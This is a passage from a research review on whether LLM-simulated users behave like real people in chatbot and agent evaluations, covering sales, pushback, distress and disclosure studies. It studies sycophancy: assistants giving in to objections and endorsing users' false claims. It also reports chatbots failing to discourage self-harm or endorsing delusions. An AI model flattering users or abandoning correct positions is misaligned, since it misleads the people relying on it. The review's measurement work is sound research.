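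The difficulty of a test that asks for an angry customer therefore depends on which model plays the customer, so scores from different user models are not comparable. Amplification is a less convincing explanation of the success rates, because removing the directions helped the agent most (by 16.7 points) when GPT-4o played the customer, even though GPT-4o had barely reacted to them. To remove the directions, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions to separate facts from manner, which may have made some tasks clearer as well as calmer.

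### What a spread can be used for

If two simulated users give success rates D points apart, at least one of those rates differs from the rate with human users by D/2 points or more. In UserProxyBench, the highest and lowest rates are 15.2 points apart, so at least one of them would be off by at least 7.6 points if chance played no part. The gap sets a lower bound on the uncertainty of a score from a single simulator, and measuring it requires no human data.

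It does not set an upper bound. Write each simulated result as

s_i = h + b + e_i,

where h is the rate with people, b is an error that all the simulators share and e_i is the error peculiar to simulator i. Comparing simulators reveals differences between the e_i, but b drops out of every comparison. Shared errors can be large. The six models that played Norwegian fifth-graders agreed to within three points, yet all of them scored far above the real children. Anyone who had taken their range as bounds on the truth would have been badly wrong, and the close agreement would have made the error look like precision.

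*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) ran 2,000 simulated conversations in which the user and the AI had partly conflicting goals, then repeated the interventions with human participants. The results suggest that people react more strongly than simulated users to visible attributes of the AI. Several simulators could therefore agree that a change to an agent makes little difference even though it matters to customers.

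Changing the simulated user seems to affect agents' rankings less than their scores. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) found the same order of models when it switched the simulated user and the judge between GPT and Gemini models. In the experiments by Shim and colleagues, the five agents also kept the same order with all five kinds of user, on both sets of tasks. The gaps between their scores changed considerably, though. GPT-4.1-mini led Qwen3-235B by 15 points with cooperative MultiWOZ users and by 32 with talkative ones. The agents' scores were mostly far apart to begin with, which made a stable order likely.

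## Simulated turns set beside real conversations

Replacing one simulated user with another can't show which behaves like a person, and participants who play customers are also acting. Logs of real conversations are a better standard because the people in them had their own goals and were free to leave.

### Continuing the same conversation

In a *same-prefix comparison*, a researcher cuts a real conversation off just before one of the user's messages. A language model receives everything before the cut (the prefix) and writes a prediction of the user's next message. The researcher classifies the real and simulated messages using the same set of categories, such as "objects" or "asks about the price". After repeating this for hundreds of conversations, the researcher compares how often each category occurs among the real messages and among the simulated ones. A single mismatch means little,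 since the same person might have answered differently on another day.

The simulated message and the real one both respond to the same agent reply after the same history, so the agent's behaviour can't explain any difference between them. In a free-running test, the two conversations soon diverge if the simulated user gives its details neatly and the person doesn't.

A same-prefix comparison covers only one message at a time, so it can miss how differences build up over a conversation. Suppose that real customers have a 10% chance of leaving at each turn and simulated customers 5%. The comparison would show a gap of 5 percentage points, but after ten turns 35% of the real customers and 60% of the simulated ones would remain. The prefix also contains samples of the person's own writing, which a simulated user working from a persona doesn't have, so the comparison may overstate how realistic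 the simulator is.

In *Real or Robotic?*, an early comparison of this kind, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested nine open models, all now outdated. Using 46 prompts, they had the models write the user's second message in 2,000 English conversations from WildChat, then compared it with the real one on 21 measures of wording, grammar, meaning and style. The simulated messages resembled the real ones only weakly. But 12 people who tried the same task did clearly better than the models only on grammar, which means much of the mismatch comes from how hard it is to guess what a stranger will write.

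The models did worse at stopping when the real user did. They continued the conversation in 87.1% to 98.6% of cases, and all nine did worse than chance at predicting whether the user would stop, while the human guessers did better than chance. The models' messages were most like the real ones when the person's first message was polite, long and free of typing errors, much as language models write.

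### Customers who do not buy

Chen applied the method to 2,790 conversations in which customers of a Chinese matchmaking service talked with an AI sales agent and decided whether to spend their own money. Most were parents looking for a partner for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of the conversations. Chen removed everything after the payment so that later messages could not reveal the outcome.

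The main measurement uses 374 of these conversations (193 with buyers and 181 with non-buyers), cut at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's messages. Claude received the prefix and a profile of the family, and wrote the customer's next message. A second model then placed the real and the simulated message on a scale of closeness to buying: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The *depth bias* is

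D = stage of the simulated message − stage of the real message.

When a real customer wrote "Busy" (0) and the simulated customer asked "How much?" (3), D was 3. Chen averaged D within each conversation, then averaged those results separately for buyers and non-buyers.

| Simulated customer | Conversations | Bias for non-buyers | Bias for buyers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 374 | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
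| DeepSeek | 200 | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude, with permission to disengage | 200 | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, but Claude resisted in only 13.5% when it continued their conversations. Claude was "considering" the purchase in 40.1% of messages, compared with 21.9% for the real customers. The share that reached "deciding" was 4.3% for both, so Claude replaced some resistance with interest but did not add purchases. Claude was also "considering" more often than real buyers were (46.6% against 33.7%), so the small average bias for buyers seems to come from errors in opposite directions that largely cancel out.

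Chen then told Claude that the customer might be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory, or might not respond. Resistance among simulated non-buyers rose to within 1.7 points of the real rate. But simulated buyers now resisted too much, and the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. Chen concludes that the model had learned to imitate disengagement but not to match it to the right customers, and that better prompts won't solve the problem.

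No simulator could meet the standard this conclusion assumes, because a customer's next message often reveals something about the outcome that the prefix doesn't. Suppose that half the customers at some point write "busy" (stage 0) and never buy, while the other half ask the price (stage 3) and do buy. A perfect simulator, seeing only the prefix, would write each message half the time. Its average stage would be 1.5, which is 1.5 too high for the non-buyers and 1.5 too low for the buyers. Its errors for the two groups would therefore differ by 3, even though it would be right about customers as a whole.

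However, a perfect simulator would have no average bias across all customers. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes (1,997 non-buyers and 793 buyers) gives an average bias of about +0.31 with the ordinary prompt and +0.02 with permission to disengage, give or take 0.1. By this measure, simulated customers given the ordinary prompt are too interested, and permission to disengage largely corrected the average bias.

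Every cut comes just before a message the customer actually sent, so the study never scores silence. Despite the paper's title, it measures resistance within the conversation, not how often customers walk away. It is also a single-author preprint about one service, in a setting where people often refuse indirectly, and no human checked the stages. When Chen had a DeepSeek model score 150 of the conversations instead, the difference between the groups was slightly larger (0.35). The difference is therefore probably not a quirk of one judge, but two models could still misread curt messages in the same way.

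### Why a sales pitch looks so effective

Chen also sorted 595 of the cuts by what the agent had just done.

| Agent's last move | Considering: real | Considering: simulated | Resisting: real | Resisting: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Push to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% | 18.9% | 10.7% |
| Answer to an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% | 31.9% | 29.8% |

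A developer who counted "considering" as progress would see a pitch beat a neutral question by 70.5 points with simulated customers, compared with 41.8 points with real ones. An agent trained on that signal would learn to pitch too readily. It would also miss about half the refusals it should learn to stop at, because simulated customers often ask about the price when real ones would decline, and that question gives the agent a reason to keep selling.

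The figures support the finding that simulation exaggerates the interest that follows a pitch, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. They don't establish Chen's stronger claim that real customers respond to pressure with resistance or no movement. Real customers resisted about as often after a pitch as after a neutral question, and the gap in resistance after a push to close (p = 0.046) is weak evidence because it is one of twelve such comparisons in the study's table. The agent chose when to use each tactic, so the figures also don't show what each tactic causes.

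### Pushback on WildChat

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examines resistance outside selling, using WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. In the main sample, both the real user and a simulated one replied to 855 challenges and 922 endorsements. GPT-6 Luna was the main simulated user. GPT-6.1 Sol labelled each reply without being told who had written it, and counted it as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant said, or insisted on their own position.

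Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both. The *stance gap* compares how much each changes between the two situations:

stance gap = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 points,

with a 95% confidence interval from about −17 to −8. This is a measure of effect fidelity, because an equal excess of pushback in both situations would cancel out. Huang ran the same test on four other models, using about 200 conversations for each of the Claude models.

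| Who replies | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Stance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +8 |

Opus pushed back more than twice as often as people did, but it responded to the assistant's stance in the right direction and by a more realistic amount than Luna did. A developer who checked only how often each simulator pushed back would prefer Luna.

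Luna's reactions depended mainly on whether the assistant was right, which GPT-6.1 Sol also judged.

| Assistant's position | Pushback: real users | Pushback: Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Correct challenge | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Incorrect challenge | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement of a correct claim | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement of an incorrect claim | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, the user argued that an outside observer never sees anything fall into a black hole, because the fall takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold, objecting that the infinite time was only an artefact of the coordinate system. This resembles the hyper-accuracy seen in experiments, though Huang did not measure what the users or the models knew.

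The size of the stance gap depends on what counts as pushback. Luna wrote that the assistant had misunderstood the request after 21.2% of challenges, compared with 5.7% for real users. Huang classed these replies separately as repairs, but many insisted on the original point in other words. If half the repairs count as pushback, the gap shrinks to about −5 points, and if all of them do, it disappears (+3). Luna's dependence on correctness remains under every definition.

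Another weakness is that GPT-6.1 Sol, which judged correctness, comes from the same family as Luna. Its "incorrect" label partly marks statements that contradict what GPT models usually say, and Luna could be expected to object to those. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged the correctness of 150 challenges, Luna's pushback rate rose from 25.4% for correct challenges to 49.5% for incorrect ones, and real users' rate rose from 13.8% to 26.6%. Both rates roughly doubled, so people may react to correctness more than the main results suggest.

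The study is another single-author preprint without human labels for its main categories. It did not assign challenges and endorsements at random, and the two kinds of conversation differed in topic and period. In the largest batch selected by a single procedure, the gap was −8 points.

### What this does to tests of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by dropping a correct answer when someone objects. A simulated user like Luna objects mostly when the objection is justified, so giving in looks like a better response in tests than it really is.

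Suppose that an assistant challenges 1,000 claims and is right about 750 of them, close to the proportion Huang's averages imply. At the rates in the table, real users would object about 204 times, and the assistant would be wrong in 29% of those cases. Luna would object about 280 times, and the assistant would be wrong in 44% of them. An assistant that gave in to every objection would therefore seem to be correcting its own mistakes nearly half the time when tested with Luna, but with real users it would be abandoning a correct position about 70% of the time.

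The simulation also hides the assistant's flattery, because Luna objects to it more often than real users do. If the assistant endorses 250 of a user's false claims, Luna objects about 145 times. Real users object about 31 times and otherwise continue the conversation with their mistake confirmed. A test that scripts the user's objections in advance avoids both problems, but it can't show how often people would object.

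### Docile customers and argumentative chatters

These argumentative users are compatible with the docile customers that Zhou and colleagues found on τ-bench, because a user can be polite and still disagree. On τ-bench, GPT-4o was more polite than people and also expressed doubt more often.

The tasks differ in what the model can dispute. It knows nothing about a τ-bench shop beyond its instructions and what the agent says, but it can check many of the claims in a WildChat conversation about physics or programming.

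Simulated users also resist differently from real ones. Chen's real non-buyers often tried to end the matter ("No need"), whereas Luna's objections and repairs keep the discussion going. Real users in Huang's data sometimes changed the subject, and simulated users never did, although the prompt probably contributed to that. All these differences would make sense if simulated users tend to stay engaged with their task, which would look like cooperation in a shop and stubbornness in an argument. No study has tested this explanation, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which pushed back less than people, doesn't fit it well. If this explanation is right, telling a simulated user to be generally more or less agreeable would make it more realistic in one kind of test and less realistic in the other.

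### Whole conversations compared in bulk

To see how a simulated user behaves over a whole conversation, researchers have to let it run freely and compare many conversations. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, did this for 24 models on coding and writing tasks from WildChat. A program extracted the goal of each real conversation, and a simulated user pursued it with a new assistant. A language model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. Another program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters.

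If p is a cluster's share of the real conversations, q its share of the simulated ones and m the average of the two, the gap is

JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m).

This measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the shares match in every cluster. To find out what a perfect simulator would score, the team compared real users with other real users who had similar goals, which gave 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246. The best for writing, UserLM-8B, scored 0.411, and it may have an advantage because its developers trained it on WildChat.

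The clusters also show that on coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom reproduced terse, businesslike users who issue commands. It added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that real users rarely wrote. Despite this friendliness, it also reproduced users who reject a proposed solution or ask for an alternative.

Many of the models resembled one another far more than they resembled people. The divergence between simulators was below 0.10 in 30% of the pairs, so they probably share many of their errors.

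Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared seven simulated users with 1,000 real dialogues on eight separate features. The dialogues covered 16 domains, such as travel, job applications and health. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to be "a human user" and 2,102 when given a persona written for the situation. The tailored persona also made its disclosure of personal facts less realistic. On that feature, its distance from real users rose from 58.0 to 91.5, where 0 is a perfect match. Its expressed emotions became slightly more realistic. Most of the simulated users also gave far more positive feedback than real users did.

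Liu and colleagues infer that such users make chatbots look better than they are. This is plausible, but they did not measure how well the chatbot performed with either group. Their rules also made simulated users stay for at least four turns and stopped them after ten, so the conversation lengths are weak evidence of when a simulated user would choose to leave.

Both studies lack the main advantage of the same-prefix comparison, because the assistant changed along with the user. People in WildChat mostly talked to older chatbots, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B in one study and GPT-4o-mini in the other. A user whose assistant makes fewer mistakes has less to complain about. Comparing real users with other real users doesn't include this change, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the assistant. Both teams also relied on language models to label or describe behaviour.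 Mehri and colleagues found only small gaps when they compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions. They attribute this to shared topics and vocabulary, but the size of their gap still depends on the descriptions.

### Simulated users in distress

Realism matters most in tests used to decide whether a chatbot is safe for someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. No known study directly compares simulated and real distressed users in such a test. The 62 mental-health dialogues in Liu and colleagues' collection don't provide this comparison, because the team chose them by topic rather than by the writer's mental state.

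Several papers on safety tests acknowledge the problem. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) bases 30 personas on 40 documented cases, but concedes that simulated users cannot fully reproduce the dynamics of real distress. *SimAI* (2026) has 42 simulated users hold long conversations with three chatbots to look for harms such as reinforced delusions. It leaves open whether the findings would hold with experts playing the same roles or with real users.

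In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated the realism of the VERA-MH test's simulated users on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 ("mostly realistic") for overall presentation and 3 ("somewhat realistic") for communication style. *VERA-MH* warns against reading much into such ratings, because clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, and people write to chatbots differently, usually more directly.

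The closest comparison with human conversations comes from tools for training counsellors. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depressed patients, built from seven models and two prompting systems, with the patients in conversations between people. The human patients wrote about 18 words per message and the simulated ones between 64 and 319. Over 40% of the human patients stayed stuck in their problem throughout the first 16 turns, whereas the simulated patients began to move on by about the third turn. The simulated patients' mood also turned from negative to positive within a few turns, and they differed less from one another than the human patients did. Mental-health professionals who read samples found the less realistic patients too articulate and too quick to propose solutions.

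If simulated users in safety tests recover as quickly as Hoang and colleagues' simulated patients, a chatbot could seem to have helped someone who would have improved whatever it wrote, and the test would seldom reach the long, repetitive stretches of a real crisis. But the study's human conversations were acted or crowd-sourced rather than taken from real therapy, and its simulated patients talked to an artificial counsellor, which may have sped up their recovery.

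In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) reverse the roles of the same-prefix comparison by keeping the real user's messages and generating the chatbot's reply. They take transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, cut them after a user's message, and have a different chatbot write the next reply. A language model then checks the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. When the team added 350 messages before the excerpt, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user mentioned suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Short simulated conversations could miss such failures.

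Real users can't react to the new replies when a transcript is replayed, so researchers can see how a chatbot continues a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray, but not whether it would have prevented the spiral. Comparing the new replies with the originals is also misleading, because the team selected excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, and delusion-related behaviour appeared in 86.2% of them but in only 50.3% of the replies GPT-4o gave when it answered again. A new chatbot could therefore appear much safer than the original without being any better than GPT-4o.

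Real distress may also be harder to recognise than simulated distress. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs four of the six authors. One user had set up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and Ash's safety classifier missed the later messages that used only the code. Clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in six of 600 randomly sampled conversations. Suicide risk is far more common among VERA-MH's personas, so a chatbot's failure rate with them would not apply to ordinary use.

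Stamatis and colleagues did not compare Ash's users with simulated ones. Moore and colleagues' transcripts of 18 people's chatbot conversations would allow such a comparison, because a simulated user could continue those conversations without exposing anyone to a chatbot again.

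## Experiments on making simulated users more faithful

Most simulated users are language models trained as assistants, and several of their faults look like an assistant's habits. They write politely and in full, cooperate, and rarely leave the conversation. Telling the model to drop these habits hasn't worked well. The persona prompt that Zhou and colleagues tried on τ-bench reduced politeness but moved the agent's success rate further from its rate with human users. RealUserSim's customers failed to match real people in most respects, even when given those people's writing habits. Researchers have therefore retrained the models, changed how they sample personas and answers, and used a program to control what the user may reveal. They can also leave the simulator as it is and correct its results with human data.

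### Training on what users wrote

Developers normally train a chat model to write the assistant's next reply. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) reversed the roles to create UserLM. The model receives a WildChat conversation up to one of the assistant's replies and learns to write the user's next message. After the last reply, it learns to produce a marker that ends the conversation. The training data had roughly a million examples from about 344,000 conversations. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what each user wanted, without the details, so that a tester can later give the model a goal. The team started from a base model because versions built from assistant models predicted users' messages less well.

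UserLM-8B resembled people more closely than GPT-4o did. A detector of AI-written text gave its messages an average score of 80% for being human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM-8B was also much better at ending a conversation where the real user had (an F1 score of 64 out of 100, compared with 1). In another test, the simulated user asked a quiz question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o dropped the role of user and tried to answer in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8B.

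Naous and colleagues then had both models play users who needed help with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. The assistant, GPT-4o, scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but no people attempted the tasks, so nobody knows which figure is closer to what real users would get. UserLM-8B also often added demands, such as forbidding Python's built-in min and max functions, and it passed on about 76% of the required information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. Both behaviors make a task harder, whether or not real users share them.

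Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanLM* that training a model to imitate a person's words teaches it the wrong things. Someone who disagrees may be sarcastic or blunt, so a model that learns to predict the exact wording may pick up details such as emojis and miss the disagreement. In their tests, models trained by imitation matched people's tone but wrote too much and often took the opposite side from the person they were simulating.

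HumanLM learns to describe the person's state of mind (beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and manner of communicating) as well as to write the response. During training, GPT-5-mini compares several candidate descriptions with what the person wrote, and reinforcement learning rewards the closest. The dataset contains 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, including book reviews, comments on news videos, replies to personal problems on Reddit, emails and WildChat messages.

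HumanLM's responses scored an average of 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with the real ones, compared with 10.4 for the best alternative. The improvement was smallest on conversations with an AI assistant, where the score rose only from 5.8 to 6.1. In another test, 111 people replied to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated replies for similarity to their own. HumanLM's reply got the highest rating from 41.4% of them, and its untrained base model's reply from 30.6%.

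These gains did not carry over to τ-bench, where HumanLM-opinion, the version for Reddit replies, scored poorly on Zhou and colleagues' index. But it did well on coding conversations from WildChat, where Mehri and colleagues found it about as close to real users as Gemini 3.1 Pro (a divergence of 0.247 against 0.246).

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the specialised models' difficulty with complicated instructions, and the training of these two models makes that plausible. UserLM was trained on goals without the kind of conditions that Mei Davis has to follow, and HumanLM-opinion was trained on replies to posts, so neither was trained to carry out a conditional instruction over many turns. A simulated customer who writes like a person but asks for the wrong chair lowers the agent's score even if the agent did nothing wrong. Both models have only about 8 billion parameters, and it is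 unclear how much a larger model or training on customer-service conversations would help.

### Drawing a wider range of users

A better model of the typical user does little to reduce variance compression if the personas are all alike. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) try to cover the whole range of human traits instead of matching how common each one is, because rare users often cause the worst failures. Their method starts from a short description of a group, such as "clients of food delivery apps in London". A language model proposes two or three dimensions on which these people might differ, such as budget and diet. A program then places personas along the dimensions, and a model expands each persona into a full description.

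The team used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code, to generate the final program, keeping the versions whose personas gave the most varied answers to questionnaires. On ten questionnaires not used in this search, the best program's personas covered 82% of the space of possible answers, compared with 73% for personas based on American population statistics and 65% for personas from a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had revised to increase diversity.

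Paglieri and colleagues also compared 100 personas with 1,000 people who had taken a standard personality test. The personas covered 62.9% of the range of human results, compared with 51.5% for personas based on population statistics and 28.1% for personas with only a name. Nearly all of the 100 personas (98%) fell within the range found among real people, so the extra variety was mostly realistic. The team suggests that testers can resample a broad population of personas to match real frequencies, but this requires data on those frequencies and can't add kinds of people that the program never produced.

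In a car crash scenario, personas from older methods stayed polite and cooperative even after a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, while some of the new personas lost their temper. This is encouraging for agent tests, but the personas did not interact with a candidate agent.

*Verbalized sampling* restores variety in the answers instead of the personas. The model lists possible answers with a probability for each, and a program can then draw from the list. In Özkan's Turkish survey data, this improved the match between simulated and real distributions by 7 to 10 points out of 100 in three model families, but it gave the simulated distributions too much spread. Narrowing them while keeping their averages reduced the spread to 1.11 times the human value and improved the match by another 2 points.

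A good match may come from memory, though. When Özkan asked for the result of a past national election, the model's distribution was closer to the official result than the survey respondents' own reports were, which he attributes to recall. He also tried two changes to a prompt, one that should have affected opinions and one that should not have. The relevant change moved the average answer by 1.13 points on a 10-point scale, and the irrelevant one moved it by 1.49. A tester comparing two agents needs simulated users to respond more to how well the agents serve people than to incidental differences in wording.

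Another option is to combine simulators that have different faults. Mehri and colleagues chose one of two models at random to play the user in each conversation. For coding, mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence from real users to 0.226, from 0.246 for the better model alone. Two groups of real users differ by 0.028, so the mixture removed about 9% of the divergence above that level. Mixing Gemma-4-31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves much like Gemma, gave 0.346, worse than the 0.297 for Gemma alone.

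Because of how this measure is defined, a half-and-half mixture of two models can't be further from real users than the two models are on average. It is closer to real users than either model only if the two are similarly good and err in different ways. The mixture keeps any errors the models share, and each conversation still has a single flawed user. If one model objects in half its conversations and the other in a tenth, the mixture may object about as often as real users do, but not necessarily in response to the agent's mistakes.

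*Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) extends the idea to 400 small add-ons to one model, each trained on text from a cluster of similar people. The company that built the system reports a median accuracy of 0.775 on survey questions about small merchants. Peng and colleagues' model scored 0.734 on the same kind of measure, though on different questions, without any personal information, so the 0.775 alone is not evidence that the add-ons capture individuals.

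### Making the agent earn information

If a simulated user volunteers everything, a test can't distinguish an agent that asks good questions from one that merely waits. A program that tracks what the user may reveal can enforce restraint more reliably than a prompt. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test companion agents, which are chatbots that offer emotional support. Each persona has a list of things the user might disclose, sorted by depth. In an invented example, a man might readily mention that he sleeps badly, admit only later that he is lonely, and reveal only at the end that he thinks his marriage is over.

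Five gates control how deep the user may go.

| Gate | What the agent has to do | Deepest disclosure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Nothing | Facts |
| Asked or natural | Ask a relevant open question, or follow the topic naturally | Facts |
| Felt heard | Reflect a feeling accurately, without judging it or overriding it with advice | Feelings |
| Felt safe | Keep this up for at least two exchanges in a row | Feelings |
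| Deep trust | Respond to a disclosed feeling without avoiding it or lecturing | Deep vulnerabilities |

An open gate lets the user disclose something but doesn't force them to. If the agent lectures the user or touches a sore point, the user falls back one gate and becomes guarded. A bland reply leaves the user no further than the second gate. A user who has reached deep trust therefore falls back three gates after a bland reply but only one after a lecture, which seems an unlikely way for people to react.

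The team used these rules to write synthetic conversations in which the same persona meets better and worse agents, then trained models on them. They tested the models by comparing how often a persona went beyond facts with a good agent and with a hurtful one. For a 235-billion-parameter model without this training, the difference was 9 points in Chinese and 14 in English. Training raised it to 53 and 68 points. The trained models no longer needed the details of each gate in their prompts.

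Real conversations alone did not teach this behaviour. A smaller model trained only on them showed a difference of 8 points, compared with 61 for one trained only on the synthetic ones. One reason is that the companion agent behaved well in only 2.3% of the rated real conversations, which left few examples of what earns trust. The rules therefore come from psychological theory rather than the data.

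Liu and colleagues checked the rules against 999 real conversations. People tended to disclose deeper material after the corresponding gate had opened. But when separate model calls judged the agent and the user, how far the gates opened did not reliably predict how deep a person eventually went. They also note that people may disclose things more freely to an AI than to another person, which would make a strictly gated simulated user too reserved. When five project members tried to tell a real next message from a simulated one, they chose the simulated one as real 37.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

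The choice of simulator affected a ranking of 12 companion agents. Removing the gate details from training moved at least one agent by three places, while rerunning the original simulator with new random choices moved none by more than one. A prompted GPT-5.1 ranked the agents in nearly the same order but gave every agent a higher score. These comparisons show that gating affects the ranking, but they don't show which ranking people would produce, because the standard is another gated simulator.

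The same principle could suit customer service, where the conditions are simpler. A program could release an order number only when the agent asks for it, which would prevent the premature disclosure that Jain and Sandhu found in τ-bench tasks. To be realistic, the program would still have to let a suitable share of simulated customers volunteer the number, as some real customers do.

### Assistants trained on simulated users, then tried on people

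All these methods try to make simulated users resemble people, but a simulated user can also be judged by how useful it is for training an assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and compared the results. If a simulator misrepresents people, an assistant trained with it should get better at working with the simulator but not with people.

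The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. It held conversations of up to five turns with a simulated user whose goal was hidden from it. Two other models, which were given the goal, scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to score higher. Only the simulated user varied. All four simulated users ran on Qwen2.5-14B. The first had only a prompt to play a human user, the second began with a real person's opening message, and the third was assigned a temperament such as "impatient". The fourth, much like UserLM, was a version of the model trained on users' messages from WildChat.

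The team first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of training. Each assistant wrote the next reply, and judges checked it against a list of about 11 requirements. Then 283 people worked with pairs of assistants on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw two replies side by side, chose one, and continued from it.

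| Simulated user in training | WildBench requirements met | Win rate over the untrained assistant on WildBench | Win rate over the untrained assistant with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-play prompt | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-play with a temperament | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
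| Trained on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In tests with people, training an assistant with the plain role-play user produced no measurable improvement (the 95% confidence interval for the assistant's win rate was 46.5% to 54.9%). Training with the user model that had learned from real messages produced a clear improvement, and people preferred that assistant to the one trained with the role-play user in 57.3% of choices. They often described it as more personal and more attentive to the conversation, though some found its replies too long when they wanted something short.

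Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated users that had not been used to train it. With the plain role-play user, the assistant trained on role-play scored 88.5 out of 100 and the one trained on the learned user model scored 88.7. With a second learned user model, built from later conversations with other assistants, they scored 73.0 and 82.8. A developer who tested only with the role-play user would have seen almost no difference between two assistants that people can tell apart, which is a failure of effect fidelity.

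Replacing the role-play simulator with the newer, larger Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B did not significantly improve the assistant. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that more capable models are not reliably better at playing users. Among the learned user models, training with the 32-billion-parameter version produced a better assistant than training with the 14-billion version (it won 56.8% of comparisons), but the 14-billion version was not clearly better than the 7-billion one.

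The study is the best evidence so far that training on real messages makes a simulated user more useful, but it covers a narrow case. The human participants did only writing tasks. On WildBench, the advantage was largest for writing and vanished for mathematics and coding. Only the weakest of the three role-play users was represented in the human study, so the advantage over a better prompt could be smaller. WildBench comes from the same source as the training messages, which may favour the learned user model, although the human study doesn't have this problem. None of the assistants used tools, and Suh and colleagues leave τ-bench to future work.

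A simulator can also be good for training but poor for measurement. If it produces difficult users far more often than they occur in life, training with it may still teach an assistant to handle them, but the measured success rates would be lower than with real users.

### Correcting a simulated score with a small human sample

If no available simulator gives the right success rate, a developer can measure its error on a few tasks and subtract it from the rest. This is the statistical calibration that Hullman and colleagues favour over trusting a resemblance. In its simplest form, people and simulated users attempt the same set of shared tasks, and

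corrected rate = s_all + (h − s_shared),

where s_all is the success rate in a large number of simulated runs, h is the rate with people on the shared tasks, and s_shared is the rate with simulated users on those same tasks.

Suppose 10,000 simulated runs succeed 78% of the time. On each of 200 further tasks, one person and one simulated user make an attempt, and people succeed on 65%. If simulated users succeed on 78% of these tasks too, the correction is −13 points and the estimate is 65%. If they succeed on 81%, the shared tasks were probably a little easier than usual, so people's 65% is slightly too high and the estimate drops to 62%. The large simulated sample only adjusts the estimate for whether the 200 tasks happened to be easy or hard.

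The adjustment is worth having only if people and simulated users tend to succeed on the same tasks. Let r be the correlation between their outcomes, and let v_h and v_s be the variances of a single human and simulated outcome (0.65 × 0.35 and 0.78 × 0.22). With n shared tasks and N other simulated runs, the variance of the corrected rate is

v_s/N + (v_h + v_s − 2r√(v_h v_s))/n.

The 200 people alone would give a 95% margin of error of ±6.6 points. At these success rates, the correction narrows this margin only if the correlation exceeds about 0.44. With a correlation of 0.7, the margin shrinks to ±4.9 points. With a correlation of 0.2, it grows to ±7.9 points even with 10,000 simulated runs, because the correction subtracts one noisy result from another.

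A weight on the simulated part avoids the loss:

corrected rate = h + w(s_all − s_shared).

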